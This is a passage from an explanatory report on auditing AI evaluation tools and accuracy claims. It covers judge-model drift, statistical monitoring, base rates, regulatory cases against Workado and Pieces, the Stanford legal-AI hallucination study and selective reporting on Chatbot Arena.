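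Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each kind of change. If the new judge is simply more lenient, the vendor can adjust the pass threshold. If it ranks answers in a different order, no adjustment will make the old scores comparable, so the vendor has to score the old answers again. If it gives almost everything the same score, the vendor should not use it for that task. They estimate that about 200 test calls are enough to tell these cases apart.

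*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that all five updates tested on student essays changed the judge's severity by more than chance would explain. Some made the judge harsher and others made it more lenient, even within one family of models. A measure of grading agreement improved from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 but got worse with 4.6, so a newer judge is not necessarily better.

Switching to another company's model can also shift all the scores. In *Benchmark Factory*, a grader from a different family ranked the agents in the same order but scored them about 11.5 points higher. At a pass mark of 70, an agent that had scored 60 would now pass without having improved. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026) found that more capable judges tended to be stricter, and it advises against mixing scores from different judges in one leaderboard.

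Changing the judge model sometimes makes almost no difference. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) replaced GPT-5.4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge on 22 cybersecurity tasks, and 99.6% of the verdicts stayed the same. At least one of those tasks had true-or-false answers, which leave little room for interpretation. Judging whether a claim about shoe returns has enough support takes more interpretation, so a faithfulness score may be less stable.

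### A monthly check with 500 fixed answers

A customer can detect many of these changes, without knowing anything about the backend, by sending the tool the same answers every month. The customer first collects 500 chatbot answers with their source texts, has knowledgeable employees label each answer good or bad, and records the tool's verdicts. The answers and labels stay the same even if the chatbot changes, so a consistent shift in later verdicts must come from the tool.

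Suppose the tool gave the right verdict on 450 answers in May and 425 in June, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%. The individual verdicts changed as follows:

| | Right in June | Wrong in June |
|---|---|---|
| Right in May | 410 | 40 |
| Wrong in May | 15 | 35 |

McNemar's test, a standard method for comparing two sets of verdicts on the same items, uses only the 55 verdicts that changed. If the tool were the same in both months, random variation would turn verdicts from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right, so the customer would expect 27 or 28 of each. The test measures how far the real numbers are from an even split:

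(40 − 15)² / (40 + 15) = 625 / 55 ≈ 11.4

If the tool had not changed, the result would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time and 11.4 less than 0.1% of the time. Using the same answers each month makes the check much more sensitive. With 500 new answers in June, the same fall in accuracy would give only about 5.7 on the equivalent test.

McNemar's test can miss a large change if the effects cancel out. If 60 verdicts went from right to wrong and 60 from wrong to right, the test statistic would be zero, even though almost a quarter of the verdicts had changed. The customer should therefore also count all the changed verdicts and compare the total with the tool's normal variation.

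Some variation is normal even when the judge's version is fixed. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that fixed-version judges change some verdicts when they repeat an identical task, and it recommends at least five repeat runs to measure how often. Averages can be much steadier. In *ReFigBench* (2026), a fixed version of GPT-5.4 scored 10,000 scientific figures three times, and no system's average score moved by more than 0.4 points. If two runs on the same day in May differed on ten verdicts and the June run differed from the May runs on 120, the tool has almost certainly changed, even if its accuracy has not.

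If each monthly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 12 independent tests have a 46% chance of at least one. Raising the threshold from 3.84 to about 8.2 keeps the yearly risk at or below 5%, and the result of 11.4 would still exceed it.

Repeating an ordinary statistical test after every new result makes false alarms more likely. In a simulation in *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), this practice produced false alarms in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative also re-scores a fixed set of human-labelled items, but uses a test designed for continuous monitoring. It detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs.

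The monthly check could miss a change of judge if a cache returns May's verdicts in June. The customer can ask the vendor to turn caching off for these requests, or add a new reference number to each source text every month so that the text is never identical. If none of 500 verdicts has changed, the customer should ask about caching before concluding that the tool is stable.

A customer without labels can still run the check by counting the answers that changed from flagged to unflagged or the reverse. The count can show that the tool changed, but not whether it got better or worse. If the check raises an alarm, the customer should stop comparing new scores with old ones until it has rescored a sample of earlier answers with the current tool.

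### Pinned versions, signed logs and hardware attestation

A vendor can offer more direct evidence of what it runs. The simplest is a pinned version, a commitment to use one dated release, such as "gpt-5.4-2026-03-05", instead of whatever the provider currently calls GPT-5.4. The vendor must also keep its instructions to the model unchanged, since editing them can change the verdicts as much as a new model can. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) recommends recording both the model version and the instructions.

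Pinning lasts only as long as the provider keeps the old model available. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that outside evaluators need continued access to the same model after an update, because they cannot repeat a test independently without it. Customers also cannot directly check that the provider has kept a pinned version unchanged, and faults like Anthropic's can change the answers without changing the version name.

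Signed logs make it harder for a vendor to revise its account. For each score, the server records the model, the version of the instructions and the time, and adds a cryptographic signature. If the customer keeps a copy, the vendor cannot alter the entry after a dispute without invalidating the signature. However, the vendor could have recorded the wrong model name from the start.

Hardware attestation can detect that kind of false entry. The software runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that protects programs and data from the server's operator. The processor calculates a hash, a short string that changes if the code or the model file changes, and signs it with a key from the manufacturer. The customer compares the hash with the expected one. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown on an Nvidia H100 processor with a small Llama model. The first word took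 9–16% longer to arrive, but total output fell by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests.

The customer then has to trust the hardware manufacturer instead of the vendor, and also needs to know what code the hash identifies. If the code is secret, a matching hash shows only that the same code ran as last month, which still rules out an unannounced update to that code. If the vendor uses another company's model as its judge, such as one from OpenAI, attestation of the vendor's server shows that it sent the right request, but not which model answered. OpenAI would have to provide its own attestation to show that.

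Zero-knowledge proofs can show mathematically that a particular model produced an output, without requiring trust in the hardware. They were still far too slow when Chauvin and colleagues reviewed them in 2025, because each proof took several minutes for a medium-sized model.

All of these methods show which software ran, or at least which software the vendor said it ran, but none of them checks whether the verdicts are correct. Suppose the shoe shop's vendor pins its judge, signs every log entry and runs everything on attested hardware, but instructs the judge to reject only contradictions. Every signature will be genuine, but the judge will still approve the invented claim about post offices every month.

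## What a claimed accuracy figure does and does not show

To show that its verdicts are correct, a vendor will usually quote an accuracy figure, such as "95% accurate". Accuracy is the share of all verdicts, both flags and passes, that match the reference labels. The figure describes one tool at one threshold, on one set of answers that particular people labelled. A customer's answers nearly always differ from the vendor's test set, so even a true figure can be very misleading.

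### A 95% accurate detector when 3% of answers are bad

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 95%, and the shoe shop runs it on 1,000 of its chatbot's answers. Thirty of the answers are bad, though the shop doesn't know that. On average, the detector would sort them like this:

| | Bad answers (30) | Good answers (970) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 28.5 | 48.5 | 77 |
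| Not flagged | 1.5 | 921.5 | 923 |

The detector is right about 950 of the 1,000 answers, so "95% accurate" is true. But only 28.5 of the 77 flagged answers are bad, a precision of 37%. An employee who reviews the flagged answers will find nothing wrong with almost two-thirds of them.

A tool that never flagged anything would be right about all 970 good answers, giving it 97% accuracy. That is two percentage points higher than the real detector's accuracy, although the tool would be useless. Accuracy gives a missed hallucination the same weight as a false alarm, and when bad answers are rare, it mostly reflects how the tool treats good ones.

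The real detector is still worth having. If the shop's staff read the 77 flagged answers, they will find 28 or 29 of the 30 bad ones. If they read 77 answers chosen at random, they would find about two. Roughly one in 600 of the answers the detector does not flag is bad, compared with about one in 33 of all the answers.

Published tests rarely use data like the shop's. About half of the answers in the AIMultiple and Blue Guardrails tests were bad. Testers have good reason to include so many, because measuring sensitivity requires plenty of bad answers. But on 500 bad and 500 good answers, the same detector would produce 475 hits and 25 false alarms, for a precision of 95%. Its precision would be 68% for a customer with 10% bad answers and 16% for a customer with 1%. Hardly any customer will get the precision that a vendor advertises from a balanced test.

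The vendor can also raise accuracy by moving the threshold. Suppose a more lenient setting increases specificity to 99% and reduces sensitivity to 60%. On the shop's answers, false alarms would fall from 48.5 to 9.7 and accuracy would rise to 97.8%, but the detector would miss 12 bad answers instead of 1.5. The shop might prefer this setting because it saves staff time, but a hospital probably wouldn't, despite the higher accuracy.

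Mistakes in the reference labels also distort a vendor's figures more when bad answers are rare. Suppose the labellers recognise all 30 bad answers among the shop's 1,000 but wrongly mark 2% of the good ones as bad, which adds about 19. A flawless detector would flag only the 30, and the vendor would calculate its sensitivity as 30 out of 49, or 61%. Labelling mistakes can also make a detector look better than it is. If neither the labellers nor the detector can recognise an outdated price, none of those misses will appear in the vendor's figures. This is a particular risk when a vendor uses one judge model to label the data and a similar one to run the product.

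### Correcting a reported failure rate

Many companies use a detector to estimate how often their chatbot fails rather than to sort individual answers. The shop's dashboard would show a failure rate of 7.7%, more than twice the true 3%. It would also understate changes. If a new version of the chatbot doubled the true rate to 6%, the rate shown would rise by only about a third, from 7.7% to 10.4%.

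A customer that knows the detector's sensitivity and specificity can remove this bias. The reported rate has two parts, the bad answers that the detector catches and the good answers that it wrongly flags:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

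For the shop, this is (0.077 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.027 / 0.90, which is 3%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

The correction requires both error rates, and an overall accuracy figure cannot replace them. Specificity matters most here. If it were 93% instead of 95%, the same dashboard figure of 7.7% would mean a true rate of only 0.8%. If it were 97%, the true rate would be 5.1%. At a specificity of 92.3%, the chatbot might never have failed, since false alarms alone would produce the 7.7%. A customer whose vendor discloses neither error rate therefore cannot tell whether its chatbot is excellent or rather poor. Errors in the sensitivity figure matter less at low failure rates. If the true sensitivity were 85%, the corrected rate would be 3.4%.

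Even a correct calculation leaves considerable uncertainty. If the shop knew both error rates exactly, its 1,000 answers would still be compatible with a true failure rate from about 1.2% to 4.8%. In practice, vendors can only estimate these error rates. If a vendor measured a specificity of 95% on 200 good answers, the true value is probably between 91% and 97%, and that range alone would allow a corrected failure rate from zero to just over 5%.

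The error rates must also come from answers similar to the customer's, because a detector's sensitivity and specificity can change greatly with the kind of text. A customer can measure both on its own labelled sample. Otherwise, it relies on the vendor having tested similar answers.

### Workado's figure for academic text

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a detector that estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a text. The detector is an evaluation product, although it judges a text's origin rather than its correctness. On its website, Workado claimed 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and said the detector was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

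The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, gives a different account in its *Complaint*, issued in final form in August 2025. Workado neither built nor trained the model behind its detector. Students in Norway made it for an undergraduate thesis and released it free of charge as RoBERTa-academic-detector. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The training data included no blog posts, Wikipedia entries, or text from Claude, Bard or GPT-4.

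The 98.3% came from the students' test on academic text. They had also tested the model on other kinds of text and posted those results online. On a mixture of human and AI-written non-academic text, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written portion. Workado's customers were mostly marketers and other writers of ordinary prose, so the lower figures were the relevant ones. The company ran no tests of its own on such text. Customers could have looked up the students' results if they knew the model's name, but Workado's website alone would not have told them where to look.

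The FTC confused accuracy with sensitivity when it announced the case. Its April 2025 press release described 53% as the detector's "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content, and an official said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". In the complaint, 53.2% is the detector's sensitivity, the share of AI-written text that it caught. The complaint does not state whether this figure and the 74.5% come from a single test with equal numbers of human and AI texts. If they do, the detector wrongly flagged only about 4% of the human-written text, whereas a coin toss would flag about half.

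The FTC's description was still fair for one type of customer. Workado encouraged marketers to submit AI-written copy to find out whether it would pass as human. If everything a customer submits is AI-written, the base rate is 100%, so accuracy equals sensitivity. The product that Workado advertised as 98% accurate was probably right about half the time for that customer.

The press release also credited the 53% to "independent testing". The testers were independent of Workado, but they were the students who had built the model. The FTC did not report any tests of its own, and Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. But the case does not depend on a dispute over measurement, because even the most favourable non-academic result was almost 24 points below the advertised figure.

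### Pieces Technologies and the rule of three

Some vendors claim error rates so low that it is hard to find enough data to support them. Pieces Technologies, a Texas company, sells software that summarises patients' records for hospital staff. The software is not an evaluation product, but the company measured its error rate itself and used the result in its marketing. *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, from Fierce Healthcare, reports that Pieces advertised a rate of "critical" hallucinations below 0.001% and a rate of "severe" ones below 1 in 100,000, which is the same number.

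By the rule of three, if a tester checks *n* cases and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent cases are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A vendor that found no hallucinations in 100 answers has therefore shown only that the rate is probably below 3%.

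To support a claim that severe hallucinations occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find none. If it found one, it would need to check about 474,000 in total. A clinician who took five minutes to compare each summary with the patient's record would need 25,000 hours to check 300,000, or more than 12 years of full-time work.

An automatic judge could check 300,000 summaries quickly, but it would make far more mistakes than there were hallucinations to find. A judge with a specificity of 99.9%, much better than any in the studies described earlier, would raise about 300 false alarms. Clinicians could review those, but they would not see the hallucinations the judge missed. If the judge caught only half of all hallucinations, finding none would be consistent with a true rate up to twice as high as if it caught them all.

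The meaning of the figure also depends on its unit. "Less than 1 per 100,000" could refer to summaries, sentences or individual facts. If each summary contained 30 facts, a company could check 300,000 facts by reading 10,000 summaries. Errors in the same summary may have a common cause, in which case the rule of three would be too optimistic. The figure also depends on which errors someone judged bad enough to count as "severe" or "critical".

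After an investigation, the Texas Attorney General announced in September 2024 that the metrics were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. At least four large Texas hospitals were sending patient data to Pieces at the time. The finding is a regulator's allegation and doesn't establish how often the software was wrong. Pieces denied wrongdoing and denied misrepresenting its hallucination rate, and the settlement involved no payment. Fox's *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company* reports that, for five years, Pieces must either disclose what each advertised metric means and how the company calculates it, or hire an independent auditor. Disclosure would let a hospital find out the unit and the number of cases, which is enough to apply the rule of three.

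### Legal research tools and the definition of a hallucination

Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answer lawyers' questions by searching databases of cases and statutes. They too are AI products, not evaluation products, and their owners made strong claims about errors without publishing test results. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said in a 2024 interview that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero".

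In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested both products, along with Ask Practical Law AI, a more limited Thomson Reuters tool, and GPT-4 without access to a legal database. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they could not later select the ones the tools did badly on. Eighty were general research questions, some from practice bar exams. Another 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise, such as asking why Justice Ginsburg dissented in a case where she had joined the majority.

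The researchers graded the responses by hand. They counted a response as hallucinated if it included a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. They counted a response as incomplete if it was a refusal, was irrelevant or cited no source for its main points.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
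| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), so the legal tools did better. The test used 202 questions, so the true hallucination rate on questions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 23% for Lexis+ AI and about 27% to 40% for Westlaw.

Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate mainly by answering fewer questions. Its rate was 17% across all questions, but about 45% when incomplete answers are excluded, compared with 21% for Lexis+ AI and 44% for Westlaw. Its vendor could honestly advertise either 17% or 45%.

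Length explains part of Westlaw's result. Its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer answer has more chances to include an error. If errors were equally likely at every point in the text, a Westlaw answer cut to 219 words would contain a hallucination about 22% of the time instead of 33%. This rough estimate suggests that the two products differed less in errors per sentence than in the share of answers containing a hallucination.

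The choice of definition mattered even more, because the vendors and the researchers counted different errors. LexisNexis called its linked citations hallucination-free, meaning that each link led to a real legal document. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would meet this standard. When they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it named a real case that another judge had decided. The link worked, so the citation was not a hallucination by the company's definition.

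A standard faithfulness score would also miss some of these errors. When asked which legal test applies to abortion restrictions, Lexis+ AI gave one that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It cited a real case that described the old test, so a detector that only compared the answer with its source might have found it fully supported. Inapplicable sources, such as outdated ones or ones from the wrong court, contributed to 38% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations. Thomson Reuters' "nearly zero" claim was also narrower than it sounds, because in the full interview the executive, Mike Dahn, was talking about invented case names and statutes.

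The labels were fairly reliable. A fourth person graded 48 of the answers without seeing the original grades and agreed on 85% of them. That much disagreement could move the rates by several points, but it could not plausibly reduce 33% to nearly zero.

### The vendors' objections and the revised study

The table includes two Thomson Reuters products because the first version of the study, released in May 2024, tested the wrong one. The researchers had asked for access to Westlaw's tool three times without success, so they used Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only a library of practical guides. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) described critics' complaints that the study compared unlike products. Thomson Reuters objected in *AI on Trial* that it had designed the product to decline questions outside its library. The objection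 was fair, since declining such a question is better than inventing an answer, and the product's 62% incomplete rate was partly a result of this design.

One critic, a law firm's head of knowledge services, asked Westlaw's tool the question about Justice Ginsburg and got a correct answer. This showed that the two products behaved differently, but one correct answer is almost no evidence about an error rate.

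Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access, and they ran their questions on the Westlaw tool in late May. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported the revised results in June. They supported the company's objection in one respect, because Westlaw's tool answered more than twice as many questions accurately as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated almost twice as often.

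Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy. Dahn said the company had used hundreds of real research questions, with two lawyers grading each answer and a more senior lawyer settling disagreements. He suggested that the Stanford questions included types that customers rarely or never ask. This could explain part of the gap, but questions with false premises are unlikely to be the main cause, because the tools were most accurate on those. Hallucination rates were also high on general research questions, the most typical use of such a product.

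Magesh and colleagues accept that their questions do not represent what lawyers usually ask, and that only the vendors know what a typical set would look like. So 33% is not an estimate of how often a Westlaw customer saw a hallucination in 2024. A vendor could make such an estimate possible by letting outsiders grade a random sample of real questions and answers, with clients' details removed. The mix of questions hardly matters for the stronger marketing claims. If a company says that it has eliminated hallucinations, a few dozen counterexamples on reasonable questions disprove it.

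LexisNexis objected to the study but also advertised it. Jeffrey Pfeifer, its chief product officer, told LawNext that the researchers had used a wider definition of hallucination, that the company's own analysis had found a much lower rate, and that a better version had come out in late April, after the tests. LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* promoted the finding that its product gave accurate answers at more than three times the rate of Thomson Reuters' product. That product was Ask Practical Law AI, and the ratio against Thomson Reuters' Westlaw tool was about one and a half.

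### How the marketing changed

The Stanford figures are more than two years old, too old to use for choosing a product today. The legal scholar Damien Charlotin, who keeps a database of court cases involving AI hallucinations, calls people who cite them against vendors in 2026 "foolish and cringe". He used archived web pages in LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* to see how the companies' claims had changed since those figures appeared.

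LexisNexis made the clearest change. In spring 2024, its website carried a post titled "How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations". At the same web address, the title now has "Trustworthy" in place of "Hallucination-Free", and the opening paragraph, which repeated the original claim, is gone. The address still contains the old wording, as does a version of the post for Australian customers.

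Other companies weakened their claims in similar ways. Casetext had said that its CoCounsel assistant "does not make up facts". After Thomson Reuters bought it, the company wrote of reducing hallucinations in its marketing and told users to verify everything. vLex replaced a passage about "safeguarding against hallucination" with the advice to "trust but verify", and a startup called UnlikelyAI dropped "hallucination-free" from its marketing. Charlotin found less exaggeration than he had expected. Thomson Reuters advised lawyers to check sources even in its early marketing, and he found little evidence that Harvey, another legal AI company, had ever promised perfect results. Harvey published a benchmark and its own hallucination rate in October 2024.

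Archived pages do not record what salespeople told customers in person, and some salespeople may have promised more. One lawyer who had filed a document containing hallucinations said the vendor Eve had assured the firm in training sessions that it had safeguards to minimise them. Another defended relying on LexisNexis's product by quoting its hallucination-free claim to the court, but was still fined $3,500. In 2026, Law360's *Attorneys Blame Legal AI Vendors As Hallucinations Increase* reported that lawyers were increasingly naming specific products when such errors reached court.

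The new wording is more honest but harder to test, because a single hallucinated citation disproves "hallucination-free", while no experiment can disprove "trustworthy". Of the companies in Charlotin's survey, Harvey gave buyers the most usable information, because it published a rate and a benchmark, so outsiders could at least ask how it had measured the rate.

### The legal duty to have evidence

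In the United States, a company that advertises a specific accuracy figure must have adequate evidence for it when it makes the claim. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices, which the FTC takes to include unsupported claims as well as false ones. Workado could therefore have broken the law even if its detector later proved to be 98% accurate. This applies both to evaluation products, such as Workado's detector, and to AI products whose makers advertise their own measurements, such as legal research tools. Texas brought its case against Pieces under the state's consumer-protection law.

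The FTC has not set a minimum number of test cases or a required method for AI accuracy claims. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims*, a law firm's commentary on the Workado case, notes that the standard of evidence is still developing. The FTC's *Decision and Order* gives the best indication of what the agency expects. It requires that qualified people carry out tests objectively, using methods that their profession accepts as reliable. Workado must also keep:

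- the test protocol and the reasons for choosing its methods and metrics
- the test data, including where it came from and how many examples of each type it contains
- a record of how the company kept training data out of the test
- an explanation of why the test data suits the product's expected uses
- the statistical analysis, including the four-cell table of hits, misses, false alarms and correct passes

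Someone with these records could work out everything in the shoe shop example, and the explanation of expected uses would have exposed Workado's original mistake. But the order requires Workado only to keep the records, not to publish them. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) described a provision that would have made the company post a summary of its evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order refers to a provision on public statements by title but does not contain one. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to also require independent testing. The Center for AI and Digital Policy also wanted Workado to publish how well its detector works. The FTC declined, saying the order already protected consumers enough.

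The order applies only to Workado, which faces a civil penalty of up to $53,088 for each violation. Other vendors can treat it as a warning, but they have no duty to keep the same records. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled that the Lanham Act, a federal law that covers false advertising, does not protect buyers, including businesses that a supplier has misled into buying an inferior product. This conflicts with Magesh and colleagues' statement that both customers and competitors can sue under the act. A rival detector company might be able to sue, but the shoe shop would have to rely on its contract or on state law.

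The duty to have evidence applies only to claims a company makes. A vendor that advertises "98% accurate" needs a test to support it, but one that promises "AI you can trust" probably doesn't, because courts generally treat such vague praise as opinion. A vendor that has never tested its detector can therefore stay within the law by publishing no error rates.

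## Selective reporting, ownership and payment

A vendor that publishes an error rate can still choose which one to publish. If it tests ten versions of its detector and advertises only the lowest error rate, the figure comes from a real test but is probably too low.

### The best of ten

Suppose all ten versions have the same true accuracy, judging 85% of answers correctly, and the vendor tests each on 200 answers. Luck will move each result above or below 85%, with a standard deviation (the typical size of the error) of about 2.5 percentage points. The best result will fall below 85% only if all ten do, which happens about once in 1,000 times. On average, the best of ten is 1.54 standard deviations above the true accuracy, so the vendor can expect to advertise about 89%.

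The figure of 1.54 comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve. If Φ(x) is the chance that one result lies below x, the chance that all ten do is Φ(x)¹⁰. This gives the distribution of the best result, whose average is 1.54. The best result exceeds the average by 0.56 standard deviations for two attempts, about 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50, so the first few attempts bring most of the advantage.

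The calculation assumes that the ten results are independent. If the vendor uses the same 200 answers each time, most versions will get the hardest ones wrong and the inflation will be smaller. If the versions differ in quality, the best result will partly reflect that difference. In either case, the vendor can remove the inflation by retesting the best version on new answers and advertising the second result.

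*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that the top score on a leaderboard is biased upward even if nobody hides results and every model takes an uncontaminated test once, because sorting by score selects for luck as well as ability. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions of oil leases in which the company that most overestimated a field tended to win it. A buyer who picks the top detector from an honest comparison of ten should therefore expect it to do somewhat worse in use than it did in the comparison.

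A vendor can also select among many settings without disclosing it. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) cites earlier research in which prompt formatting alone changed one model's accuracy by up to 76 points. That is an extreme case, but a vendor that tries several prompts, judges and thresholds and reports one combination is reporting the best of many results, even if its staff don't think of it that way.

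### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case concerns Arena, whose leaderboard was then called Chatbot Arena. Its scores come from the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates skill from wins and losses. The chance that model A beats model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes, and a lead of ten points means winning just over 51%.

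In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of 2 million Arena comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some developers tested several unreleased variants of a model under anonymous names and published only the score of the one they released. They counted 27 such variants from Meta and ten from Google between January and March 2025, when Meta was preparing to release Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for images. The startup Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none.

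The researchers' records include text the models generated about their own identity, which is weak evidence of who made them. But Arena did not dispute the count in its published reply.

Llama 4 also showed that the model on a leaderboard might not be the one customers can get. In early April 2025, Meta's Maverick model rose to second place on Arena's leaderboard, but users who tried Maverick were puzzled because it did not seem that good. Meta had entered a version called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to please human voters. Arena released more than 2,000 of the battles for inspection and added the publicly downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd.

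Meta's second-place model was a different version from the downloadable one, which ranked 32nd. Most of the gap was therefore probably a real difference in how much voters liked the answers, so it does not show how much testing 27 variants raised Meta's score. Choosing among those variants may have helped Meta find the version voters liked best.

To measure the effect of selection directly, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena that they were identical. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four models ranked between them. They then submitted two variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

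The 95% confidence intervals on the identical copies were about 21 points either way, so two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. The gap between the copies is ordinary chance variation. The 38-point gap between the different variants probably reflects a real difference, since it would arise by chance only about 3% of the time if these were the only two the researchers compared.

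A developer with several variants also receives more data, because Arena passes voters' questions to the models it tests. Singh and colleagues' own share of the questions rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) had together received 29.7%. A model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day, while the highest figure for Reka was 3.3%.

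They also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles without any notice to their makers, while Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. These figures add up to more than 243, so at least nine of the 205 were on the official list and shouldn't be described as silently retired. But at least 158 had almost stopped appearing without being listed. A model that no longer meets new opponents keeps a score based on old questions, which makes its rank less reliable.

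Eight of the 13 authors worked for Cohere or its research arm, and Cohere has models on the leaderboard. Another author was affiliated with the Allen Institute for AI, which also has models there. The paper discloses Cohere's entries and explains that the study began after one of them seemed to appear in too few battles. Cohere's interest is a reason to examine the study's choices closely, as Arena did.

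### Arena's reply

The most important dispute was over how much private testing can raise a score. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected to the claim that it could add more than 100 points. It said the researchers had drawn random numbers from a bell curve whose width they had chosen, and that this width determined the result. Arena's technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* added that the simulation confused real differences between variants, which a good benchmark should find, with luck, which fades as votes accumulate. Arena estimated that luck added about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

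A rough calculation supports Arena's figure. For evenly matched models, the standard deviation of a score after n votes is about 347/√n points, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. The highest of 50 such scores is on average about 2.25 standard deviations too high, or 14 points, which is close to Arena's 11. The excess would be larger with fewer votes, and Arena's current policy allows it to stop at 1,000.

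| Identical variants tested | Expected excess with 1,000 votes each | Expected excess with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

None of these is close to 100 points. The paper now gives two inconsistent figures, about 100 points for ten variants in its summary and about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text. For the second figure to hold, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 27 points. Luck alone would not produce that much spread, but real differences between variants plausibly could, since the two versions of Aya-Vision-32B were 38 points apart. Arena was therefore right that luck contributes little, but a developer with 20 candidates can still gain much more than 11 points, as Singh and colleagues argued.

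The larger gain may be a problem, depending on how the reader uses the ranking. If Meta finds and releases the variant that voters like best, the score fairly measures that variant's appeal. The score is less fair for comparing Meta with a university group that entered its only model without a trial. It is also a weaker measure of general quality, because a developer that picks the winner on Arena may pass over a variant that is better at something voters rarely check, such as factual accuracy.

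Arena replied that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped and that the gap between their scores was within "expected statistical noise". It also complained that the researchers had left out the intervals, though the published paper includes them. Arena was right that the scores gave no evidence of a difference in quality, but nobody had claimed they did. Its objection does not answer the argument that a developer can exploit noise by submitting the same model twice and keeping the better score.

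Arena denied favouring large laboratories. It said that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that large ones submitted more because they built more. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. This is a good answer to the charge that Arena refused small developers, but a weaker one to the charge that only some developers knew they could test multiple variants. Singh and colleagues say they learned of the practice only when they contacted Arena in November 2024. Arena pointed out that it had published rules on unreleased models in March 2024, but in the same reply it promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that everyone could test multiple variants, so the earlier version presumably did not.

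The dispute over open models was mostly about how to define "open". Arena objected to a statement that open models made up 8.8% of the leaderboard and gave its own figure of 40.9%. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models. It excludes open-weight models such as Llama, whose weights are public but whose licence or training data are not fully open. The published paper reports 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight models, a total of 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

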